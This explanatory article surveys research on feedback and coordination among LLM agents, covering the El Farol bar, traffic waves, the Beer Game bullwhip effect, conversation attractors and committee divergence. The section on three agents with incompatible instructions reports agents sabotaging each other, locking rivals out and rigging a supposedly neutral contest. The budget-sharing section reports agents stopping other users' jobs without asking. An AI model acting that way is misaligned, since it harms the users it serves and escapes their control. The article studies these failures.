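The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this kind of coordination failure into a well-known puzzle named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to the bar, which is pleasant only if 60 or fewer turn up. They all know past attendance but not what the others plan to do.

If 40 people came to the bar last week and everyone expects the same again, all 100 go. The next week everyone expects 100, so nobody goes, and the week after that they all come back. Even a cleverer forecast is always wrong if everyone shares it, because all 100 people go when it is 60 or fewer and nobody goes when it is higher.

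Arthur's solution was to give his agents varied forecasting rules. Each agent kept several simple rules and used whichever had recently been most accurate, according to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026). Attendance then fluctuated around the limit, and the mix of rules kept it from falling into a repeating cycle.

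Variety dampens the swings by lowering the gain. Suppose 40 of the 100 people always go, 10 never do, and each of the other 50 goes if last week's attendance was below a personal limit, with the limits spread evenly from 0 to 100. Attendance is then 90 minus half of last week's figure. If it starts at 40, it goes to 70, 55, about 62 and about 59, and settles at 60. Two extra visitors one week now change only one person's decision the next, whereas a single extra visitor could change all 100 decisions when everyone had the same limit.

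The minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997, is a simple model of this problem. An odd number of players each pick one of two options, and those in the minority win. If 101 players all think alike and pick the same option, nobody wins. If they toss coins, about 46 win on average. At most 50 can win, so coin tossing is hard to beat, and shared reasoning can easily do worse.

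Even a weak tendency to act alike is costly. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of attendance when N agents each go with probability p and every pair of choices has correlation ρ:

N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ].

If 100 agents each attend with probability 0.6 and choose independently, attendance typically varies by about 5 around 60. A correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices raises that variation to about 16.

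### LLM agents at the bar

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments in which groups of three or four LLM agents competed for one or two places at a bar over 30 to 100 rounds. The agents saw recent attendance but couldn't communicate. With four agents and two places, smaller models overfilled the bar in 53.8% of rounds and larger models in 72.5%. Agents that decided whether to go by tossing a coin would have overfilled it in 31.25%.

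The claim that larger models do worse is weakly supported. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' prompts and in the method of adding randomness. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. The bar has two places, so it is overfilled only when at least three of the four agents are there. At an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent must therefore have been in an overfilled bar in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they put 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in a group whose average is 21%.

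Prompts had a clearer effect. In groups of three with one place, agents told to be cautious overfilled the bar in 25% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. The paper compares these figures with 25.9%, the rate for agents that each go a third of the time. But the agents were told to win as many rounds as possible, and staying home from a crowded bar also counted as a win. Under those rules, agents that all go with the same probability do best by going half the time, which overfills the bar in 50% of rounds. The cautious agents overfilled it less often than that, and the other two types far more often.

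The optimists' choices were also almost uncorrelated. They overfilled the bar because each went nearly every time. This outcome was bad for them, but it was stable rather than an oscillation. Caution also had a drawback, because for the agents that went least often, the longest spell without a place averaged 74 rounds.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid where they could move and talk. A bar in the middle became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The prompt set no goal. Only agents inside the bar could feel the crowding, and messages reached only nearby agents. In all ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above that threshold.

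The agents never had to decide all at once, which is probably why attendance didn't swing between full and empty. They started in different places, needed time to walk to the bar, and could leave one by one. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside that stayed at each step fell from 76.5% to 42.4%, so some left and others remained. Agents that had been inside longer were more likely to stay. Attendance was steady but a little too high, and many of the agents' messages were about enjoying each other's company.

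### Does it help to see what the others do?

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how much agents could see of each other. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played six games of 20 rounds each, for a total of 1,080 episodes. By default, an agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. The researchers then added links, each of which showed one agent another's past actions, up to the 90 needed for every agent to see all the others.

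The table gives the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less.

| Game | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring an option whose value is the same for all | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Hunting together, where success needs all ten | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| El Farol bar | 192 | 125 |
| Paying into a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Paying into a pool that must first reach a target | 3,628 | 2,793 |

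In the sixth game, agents had to make their guesses add up to a hidden number, and links brought them closer to it. Observation therefore tended to help when the agents' interests matched the group's, although the gain in the hunting game wasn't statistically significant. It tended to hurt when each agent could gain at the others' expense. At the bar, however, a few links helped before more links did harm.

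The two kinds of harm come from different dynamics. In the shared-pool game, each token an agent contributed returned half a token to that agent and five to the group. Agents that saw others contribute little contributed less themselves, so the group moved towards a stable outcome that was bad for everyone. At the bar, agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do, so if they have all seen the same crowd, they all avoid it together.

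The bar results were poor even without links. An agent earned 10 in an uncrowded bar, 1 at home and −2 in a crowded bar (one with seven or more of the ten agents). If all ten agents had decided by coin toss, they would have averaged about 510 each, and if all had stayed home every time, they would have scored 128 each. With all the links in place, the agents scored slightly below 128.

The pattern of links also affected payoffs. With 40 links, two tight groups joined by a narrow bridge did worst in all three games where observation hurt, with payoffs 13–33% lower than in the best layout. The study covers one small model and only one game about crowding, so it is good evidence that letting agents observe each other can lower payoffs, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with stronger models.

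### When differences make things worse

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the road. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) repeated the experiment in a simulation with 22 copies of the LLM GLM-4-Flash. Every half second, each copy chose how much to change its car's speed, while a conventional program intervened to prevent collisions. For comparison, they also let a conventional car-following program drive all the cars.

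| Drivers | Average speed (m/s) | Spread of speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 7.81 | under 0.001 |
| The same, with lasting differences between cars | 6.80 | under 0.001 |
| The same, with brief random jolts | 7.79 | 0.157 |
| The same, with longer-lasting random jolts | 7.70 | 0.366 |
| LLM | 5.44 | 2.12 |

Only the LLM drivers produced strong waves. When five of the 22 cars had LLM drivers, traffic became congested in 6 of 11 runs, and with six it became congested in all 10.

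Qi and Guan blame moment-to-moment differences between the drivers' decisions. In one case, three neighbouring cars had nearly the same speed and gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres ahead of them, but two drivers slowed by 0.1 m/s and the third sped up by 0.5 m/s. In the run they examined most closely, at least one pair of drivers made opposite choices in similar conditions in 18% of the half-second steps. The drivers didn't have lasting personalities, though, and no car showed the same tendency in all five of the runs compared.

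The comparison doesn't fully establish this explanation, because all the conventional cars in the table used one program that reacts to gaps in a stable way. Qi and Guan also tested a second program at a setting they expected to be slightly unstable, but speeds barely varied (a spread of 0.035 m/s at most, with a delay added). The LLM's reactions to gaps may still amplify small disturbances much more than that program's do, even if every driver is perfectly consistent. Making the LLM's output much less random barely changed the spread of speeds (1.97 m/s at the lowest setting), which fits that possibility. Disagreements among the drivers probably start the waves, but whether the waves grow depends on how the drivers react.

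### Why difference helps at the bar and hurts on the road

A bar responds to the total of everyone's choices, while a car responds to the difference between its own speed and that of the car ahead. Take two agents whose choices each have variance σ² and whose correlation is ρ. Then

variance of the sum = 2σ²·(1 + ρ)

variance of the difference = 2σ²·(1 − ρ).

When two agents' actions have a correlation of 0.8, their sum has a variance of 3.6σ² and their difference only 0.4σ². Similar agents therefore make the size of a crowd vary more but keep the gap between cars steadier. One person going to the bar offsets another staying home, whereas a driver speeding up and the driver ahead slowing down both shrink the gap between them.

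The effect of differences also depends on whether they last. At the bar, lasting differences between people's limits lower the gain, because a change in attendance changes only a few people's decisions at a time. On the ring road, lasting differences between the conventional cars lowered the average speed but caused no waves. Differences that change every half second keep disturbing the traffic, and each disturbance can grow as it passes from car to car.

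Requiring all agents to be diverse would therefore help with queues, bandwidth and power supplies, where total demand matters. It could do harm in a convoy, or anywhere else that agents have to match their neighbours.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents at the bar can take turns, but Anthropic also tested a conflict with no such compromise. It had three copies of a model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each model went through 120 episodes of up to four hours each.

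With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work and protected their own, then automated both and used increasingly aggressive methods. Each agent's defence looked like an attack to the other two, which led to runaway escalation.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
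- **Truce:** all three agreed to stand down or on some other way to settle the matter.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and in many of these the agents apologised, cleaned up what they had done and asked for a human to step in.

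More capable agents were not always more restrained. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before reaching a truce, and such a run still counts as a truce if the agents later undo the lockout. More capable agents can also use force sooner. Mythos 5 looks almost perfectly restrained when judged only by how its runs ended, but in a real system the agents might do damage before they reach a truce.

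A truce can also fail users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents conceded and abandoned their instructions, though none of their users had agreed to a contest.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Most people's requests conflict less sharply than that. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied everyday cases in which users want different things but could compromise. They tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios with four kinds of shared resource: a computing budget, a queue for adding code before a release deadline, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. In each scenario they compared a single agent that served everyone (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

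Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four. The table shows how close each came to the best possible result, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

| Resource | Coordinator | Team that can talk | Team with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | beat the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Code queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

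Agents sharing the computing budget had almost the opposite problem to Anthropic's flooded queue. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. No agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide bad treatment of individual users.

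The most effective fix for the budget was adding a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own and instructions to put the most valuable work first. In the code queue, telling every agent the order of priority produced most of the improvement, and Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead. In the clinic, the agents needed firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering them an alternative. Only the teams, not the coordinators, received these extra instructions, so the last column shows that teams can improve, but not that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator.

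Messaging didn't always help. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%). The teams without messages could still read shared patient notes, which carried much of the same information.

Group orders failed largely because agents didn't read requests in time. In each scenario, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request almost always went to the agent that later placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. The order honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the agent had read it, compared with 19–36% when it hadn't.

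The researchers then reran failed orders with different fixes. Each fix should be compared with a rerun that has no fix, because some orders would have succeeded the second time by luck.

| Change | Opus 5 orders rescued | Sonnet 5 orders rescued |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

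Appointing a lead agent with the final say made no real difference here, although it was the best fix for the computing budget. A lead doesn't help if it still acts before reading the requests.

Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. It is expensive to use because one pass with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They also point out that systems that arise on their own may have no lead agent. People from different companies might not trust one agent to act for all of them, but the owner of an ordering platform can make every agent read its messages first without anyone else's agreement.

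## Do LLM agents amplify swings along a supply chain?

The Beer Game, a classroom supply-chain exercise, tests feedback between LLM agents more cleanly than the bar or the ring road does. Its rules fix the delay, researchers can measure how much the swings grow at each stage, and one group has tried several remedies on the same chain.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player fills the order from the stage below as far as its stock allows, then decides how much to order from the stage above or, at the factory, how much to produce. In one common version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes costs 1.00. The players want to minimize the chain's total cost, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees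 what customers buy.

Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This one change can cause large swings in orders, and the swings grow at each stage towards the factory. Economists call this growth the bullwhip effect.

The engineer Jay Forrester studied such swings at MIT in the late 1950s. In 1989 John Sterman analysed how people play the game and found that they pay too little attention to goods they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra every week until the first delivery arrives three weeks later. By then the player has ordered 30 extra cases to fill a gap of 10. The longer the delay, the more weakly players have to react to keep the swings from growing.

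Orders can also swing when nobody makes a mistake. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed four causes of the bullwhip effect. Companies treat incoming orders as a guide to future demand, exaggerate their orders when goods are scarce, save up small orders to place one large one, and stock up when prices are low.

### How much amplification comes from delay alone?

Suppose a retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last p weeks and keeps enough stock, on hand or on the way, to cover L weeks of it. If customers buy one extra case, the retailer replaces that case and also raises its target stock by L/p, so its order rises by 1 + L/p. When that week drops out of the average, the target falls again and the order falls by L/p. If demand in different weeks is unrelated, the variance of the retailer's orders divided by the variance of demand is

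(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

In 2000, Drezner, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave this as a lower bound, because adjustments to safety stock can add to it. With L = 3 and p = 5, the bound is 2.92. They also showed that when the stages of a chain don't share data, each stage forecasts from the orders it receives, so the bounds multiply. If every stage can see customer demand, only the lead times add up, so the formula for the second stage uses L = 6.

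| Stage | Amplification without shared data (at least) | With customer demand shared (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Wholesaler | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Distributor | 24.9 | 11.1 |
| Factory | 72.7 | 17.3 |

Sharing demand therefore reduces the bullwhip effect but can't eliminate it. Averaging demand over more periods also helps. With p = 20, the retailer's figure falls from 2.92 to 1.35, but the retailer takes longer to notice a real change in demand.

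The swings in this model grow from stage to stage but not over time, so a one-week rise in demand eventually stops affecting anyone's orders. *Characterization of the Bullwhip Effect in Linear, Time-Invariant Supply Chains* shows how to bound the amplification from the ordering rule alone, whatever customers do. This method works for a fixed linear rule, which an LLM agent doesn't have, so researchers have to measure the agent's amplification from the orders it places during play.

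### Are LLM agents steadier than people?

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each stage of a supply chain to an LLM agent and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026). Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged 3,207. GPT-4o mini, an older model, averaged 7,093, while the newer GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142. Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, had the lowest cost, at 728. (One table in the paper attributes this result to an older Qwen model, apparently by mistake.) With a spending limit and shared customer demand, Qwen's cost fell to 652, 80% below the students' average.

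Much of that 80% comes from a few student teams with very high costs. The median cost among the 11 teams in the comparison was 1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's average, and the best team's cost of 696 was slightly below Qwen's average without any help. The comparison already excludes a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found something similar in a version where weekly demand was a random number from 0 to 8. They tested two DeepSeek and two GPT models, running a team of four identical agents 32 times for each model. Orders became more variable towards the factory with all four models. The variance of orders averaged between 29 and 58 for the LLMs, against 1,148 and 8,434 in two human studies. Most of that difference came from extreme human games. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the LLMs and 20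 and 31 for people.

Like the people Sterman studied, the agents also took too little account of goods already on the way when they placed orders. A conventional program that adjusted its stock to recent demand showed no statistically significant amplification in the same chain, so people may be too easy a benchmark.

### Identical games with different results

Long and colleagues also ran three models through a 25-week game 30 times each. The demand, prompts and rules were the same every time.

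| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Comparing these averages with the 20-week ones implies that each of the five extra weeks cost three to five times as much as a week in the shorter game. Swings that grow over time would produce this pattern. A company that tested for only 20 weeks would see only about half of the 25-week cost.

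Long and colleagues use "agent bullwhip" to mean a spread in orders between runs that grows along the chain or over time. For a given week, such as week 15, they calculate the variance of each stage's order across the 30 runs. If the wholesaler's variance is larger than the retailer's, the chain has amplified the spread. The classical bullwhip effect is instead an increase along the chain in how much orders vary from week to week within one game. With Qwen, the retailer's orders were similar in every run, but the spread was much larger at the distributor and factory and grew as the game went on.

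Some variation in orders comes from customers and some from the agents themselves. The total is the sum of the two:

variance of orders = variance caused by demand + average variance when demand is fixed.

Long and colleagues call the growth of the second part along the chain "decision bullwhip". To isolate it, they kept customer demand at four cases a week. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences were largest far from the customer. A program that simply passed on each order it received would have ordered four cases every week in every run.

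They also prove that small inconsistencies can accumulate in a simplified chain. Suppose each agent aims for four weeks of forecast demand, gives the latest order a weight of 0.2 in its forecast, and misjudges its target at random by about one case. The retailer's orders then typically vary by 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 10. Halving every agent's error halves both numbers, so the factory's orders still vary at least seven times as much as the retailer's.

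Long and colleagues found that asking each agent the same question 10 or 100 times per order and using the most common answer did not reduce the variation between runs. Using the median answer gave similar results. They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, so more answers repeat the same faulty reasoning. A vote can also be unstable when two answers are almost equally common. If a model gives one order 52% of the time and another 48%, a vote of 100 picks the less likely one about a third of the time. That changes the agent's stock, which affects every later decision.

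### Which remedies worked?

Choosing a better model made the largest difference. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and moving from Llama 3.3 70B to the newer Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. But two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Microsoft's Phi-4, were unusable because they broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

The table shows average costs over 20 weeks for two remedies that require no training.

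| Model | No remedy | Budget limit | Current customer demand shared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 |

Rewording the prompt was less reliable. In Long and colleagues' results, telling agents to minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of total costs, cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 44% but raised GPT-5 mini's by 22% and Qwen's by 70%. They nevertheless describe the effect on advanced models as negligible.

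Using a better model in only one position can do harm. Jiang and colleagues replaced one agent in a chain of weaker models with a reasoning model. This helped when the new agent was the retailer. In any other position, the new agent reduced its own costs but made orders more variable and raised the chain's total cost. A stronger agent that sees only distorted orders may respond to them in ways that better serve itself.

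Skill at managing a single shop's stock doesn't predict stability in a supply chain either. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several inventory problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only one not biased towards average demand when ordering for a single shop, but it amplified orders the most in the Beer Game.

Long and colleagues obtained the best results by training Qwen-3 4B with reinforcement learning. The model played batches of simulated games with random demand, and training made a decision more likely if it led to lower costs than comparable decisions in the same batch. One model learned from all four stages, and a separate copy then ran each stage using only that stage's information. The results below are for the 25-week game.

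| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a budget limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Trained on all four stages | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The budget limit made results as consistent as training did, but costs were higher. Each agent could spend up to twice the total customer demand, which was 184 cases over 25 weeks, so at a price of 1 per case it could order 368. The limit stops panic buying from going on indefinitely, but it doesn't improve an agent's decisions below the limit, and someone has to know demand well enough to set it. Adding the limit to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

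The researchers compared four kinds of reward. The one that worked best, and produced the results above, scored each agent each week on its own costs from then onwards. The paper credits the success of training to "system-level rewards", meaning that agents learn from the whole chain's cost, but the system-wide element was that one model learned from every stage's experience.

When each stage trained a separate model on its own costs, extreme orders remained and the chain performed worse than with no training. One possible reason is non-stationarity, if each model was learning while the other three kept changing. Another is that each model learned from only one stage. Separate companies would struggle to copy the successful method because they would have to pool their cost data. A company could set a budget limit without anyone else's agreement, but the study tested the limit only with all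 four agents using it.

### Why do studies disagree about shared data?

In the formula, customer demand is the most useful information to share. Sharing it helped all four models in Long and colleagues' 20-week games. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, reducing its cost by 69%. More advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone.

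Sharing inventory data has produced conflicting results. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 models without reasoning modes and found that it significantly reduced order variance with only two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4, orders became steadier at the retailer and wholesaler but much more variable at the distributor and factory.

| Study | Data shared | Effect on swings |
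|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Every stage's stock and backlog | Smaller with all four models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Information about partners | Smaller, for example a ratio of 4.45 instead of 13.78 with Qwen-2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | The supplier's stock, backlog and lead time | Usually smaller, but depended on the agents' attitude to risk |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every stage's stock plus goods on the way | Smaller with 2 of 11 models |
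| Long and colleagues | Stock or goods on the way | Little benefit, and often larger |

The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues' ratio, for instance, uses standard deviations, so it must be squared before it can be compared with a ratio of variances. Its fall from 13.78 to 4.45 is a fall from about 190 to 20 as a ratio of variances.

Differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement, because studies of the same model, DeepSeek-V3, also got different results. Sharing data clearly steadied the model in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but in Zhang and colleagues' only the retailer improved significantly. Zhang and colleagues' game lasted 48 weeks instead of 20, which gave errors more time to build up. The prompts also differed. Jiang and colleagues told agents with shared data to use it to make "globally optimal decisions" and told agents without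 it to rely on their own situation, so some of the improvement may come from the instructions.

The studies also used different thresholds for statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues counted a result only if its p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if sharing had no effect) was below 0.01. The results for three of the four uniform teams in Jiang and colleagues' study would have missed that threshold, with p-values between 0.018 and 0.044.

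Wang and colleagues found that amplification depends heavily on the agents' instructions. They asked agents to be cautious, neutral or willing to take risks, and measured how much the variance of orders had grown by the time orders reached the factory. Without shared data, the variance grew by a factor of 109 with neutral agents and 54,216 with cautious ones, which ordered too much to avoid running out. If these factors are relative to customer demand, the factory's orders with cautious agents typically varied by about 600 cases, although customers never wanted more than eight in a week.

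Sharing data cut the cautious agents' factor to 378 and the neutral agents' to 6.3. With risk-seeking agents, it cut the factor at the factory from 246 to 112 but made orders more variable at the retailer and wholesaler. These agents kept little stock and placed sudden large orders when it ran out, and seeing their supplier's stock didn't remove the need for those orders.

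## Do LLM agents that talk to and check each other converge, swing or drift?

Orders in the Beer Game are numbers, so swings are easy to see. Agents that talk to each other exchange text, which researchers first have to turn into numbers. Many use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Others have each agent score the options in every round. With these methods, researchers have found conversations that drift to a familiar end, committees that split after nearly identical starts, and large groups that settle on the same biased choice every time.

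### Conversations that end in the same place

In 2025 Anthropic described free conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4. Nearly all of them moved from consciousness and philosophy to spirals of gratitude, and then to something like spiritual bliss, a researcher recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*. Late in the conversations, the copies sent each other spiral emojis and one-word affirmations. Even in automated tests that gave the model a specific task, about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns. Anthropic hadn't trained the model to behave this way, and called the state an attractor.

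In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) repeat one proposed explanation, that each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, warmth would grow 17-fold in 30 turns. The conversation would run away at first, then settle once the words couldn't get any warmer. The explanation is plausible, but Ko and Geiping add that the phenomenon is still poorly understood.

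When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the bliss state, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Nautilus.

Newer Claude models have different attractors. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. With Opus 4.1, 32% of conversations ended in the bliss state, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Instead, 66% of conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 dwindled to single emojis, and 55% of those between copies of Claude Mythos Preview kept returning to the subject of being unable to finish.

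Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in other companies' models too. They had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each and tracked the embeddings. When both agents ran on the same model, debates began in much the same region and then moved towards a final region typical of that model. This also happened when the agents had no side to defend. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar regions.

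The paper's main score for how distinct these regions are is less convincing. The score is the average squared distance from a model's end points to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own end points. The paper counts anything above 1 as separation, but the score is always above 1 because the distance between two sets of points includes the spread within each set. Two models with identical regions would each score 2, and four of the eight models score below 2.

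When different models debated, their end points were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. The models often influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, and its partners began to comment more often on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way, though it had only one partner in the reported pairs. Agents without an assigned side settled at a level of support typical of their model instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

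Text can also cycle. Ko and Geiping cite a finding that when a model keeps paraphrasing its own paraphrases, it ends up alternating between two versions.

### New words without new meanings

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran much longer conversations. Three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or outside information. The researchers ran three of these conversations for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

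The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it began. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated, the second half of a run differed from the first ten rounds by an average of 0.19. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely, by 0.14 on the same scale.

None of 13 remedies reliably helped, including mixing models from different families, adding agents and injecting outside material every 30 rounds. Raising the randomness of Phi-4's output from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied its vocabulary by 36 but cut its range of meaning from 0.15 to 0.02. The range may have fallen because an embedding program gives all gibberish similar numbers. Training a model for variety made separate runs less alike, but only because each run got stuck repeating its own nonsense.

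Most of these tests used three runs per condition, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. A single model that reread its own output slowed down similarly. The narrowing may therefore come from feeding text back into a model, with or without a conversation partner.

### Committees that split after the same start

LLM agents can converse in a predictable style and still reach an unpredictable decision. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five LLM agents discuss 12 policy scenarios, each with three options, for 20 rounds. In every round, the agents argued and stated how strongly they favoured each option.

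In one set of experiments, the researchers removed all randomness, so that repeating a run gave identical text. They then reworded or reformatted the scenario in 20 ways that kept its meaning. Committees given different versions drifted apart over the rounds and often made different final decisions. Agents that judged the scenario once, without discussion, were often less sensitive to the wording, so discussion seems to have amplified existing differences.

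Other experiments repeated the same prompt through commercial services, which can give slightly different answers even with the randomness setting at zero, as it was here. To measure how fast the runs separated, the researchers averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and calculated D(t), the average distance between runs in round t. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. The line's slope, λ, estimates a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby paths separate. The table gives the results for one health policy scenario, with about 20 runs per committee.

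| Committee | λ | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Giving the agents roles and mixing models each made a committee less stable, but the two effects were not additive. In this scenario, removing the chair, who pulls the discussion together, reduced λ more than removing any other role. It also reduced λ in the four other scenarios tested, though the evidence was strong in only two of the five. Shortening the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to three reduced λ in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it, which suggests that rereading old arguments is part of the feedback loop.

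### Is this chaos?

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, was titled *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*. The new title drops "chaotic", and Shimao and colleagues say λ measures instability in practice but doesn't prove chaos in the mathematical sense.

A positive λ over 18 rounds has simpler explanations. If each committee's average preference took an independent random step every round, the typical distance between runs would grow with the square root of time, and fitting the same line to that growth would give a λ of 0.051. Both committees with roles are close to this value, and only the mixed committee without roles is well above it. For the most stable committee, exponential growth and a straight line between the same end points differ by less than 2%, so it is hard to tell from the data which one fits better.

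Random steps can't explain the results of experiments that had no randomness. But if a committee has two stable decisions, a small change in wording could tip it towards one or the other. The runs would separate for a while and then stop separating, which is lock-in rather than chaos. Preferences also have limits, so the distance between runs can't grow for long. Convincing evidence of chaos would need much smaller initial differences, far longer runs, and a growth rate that stays the same however small the initial difference is.

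Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, found one way such a split can begin. A model run without randomness always writes the most likely next token, and sometimes two tokens are nearly tied. When they nudged the model's internal state at a near tie, the text changed within ten tokens in 11.8% of 5,120 trials. Where one token was clearly the most likely, the text didn't change in any of 2,560 trials.

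The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording stayed different in all 15, but preferences or decisions changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three. The researchers selected these cases, so the counts don't measure how often a tiny change alters a decision in ordinary use.

### Larger groups can be more predictable and more biased

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words, such as "her" and "his". They gained points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and all agents in a group ran on the same model. To simulate large groups, the researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word given each possible memory, then drew the agents'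 choices from those probabilities.

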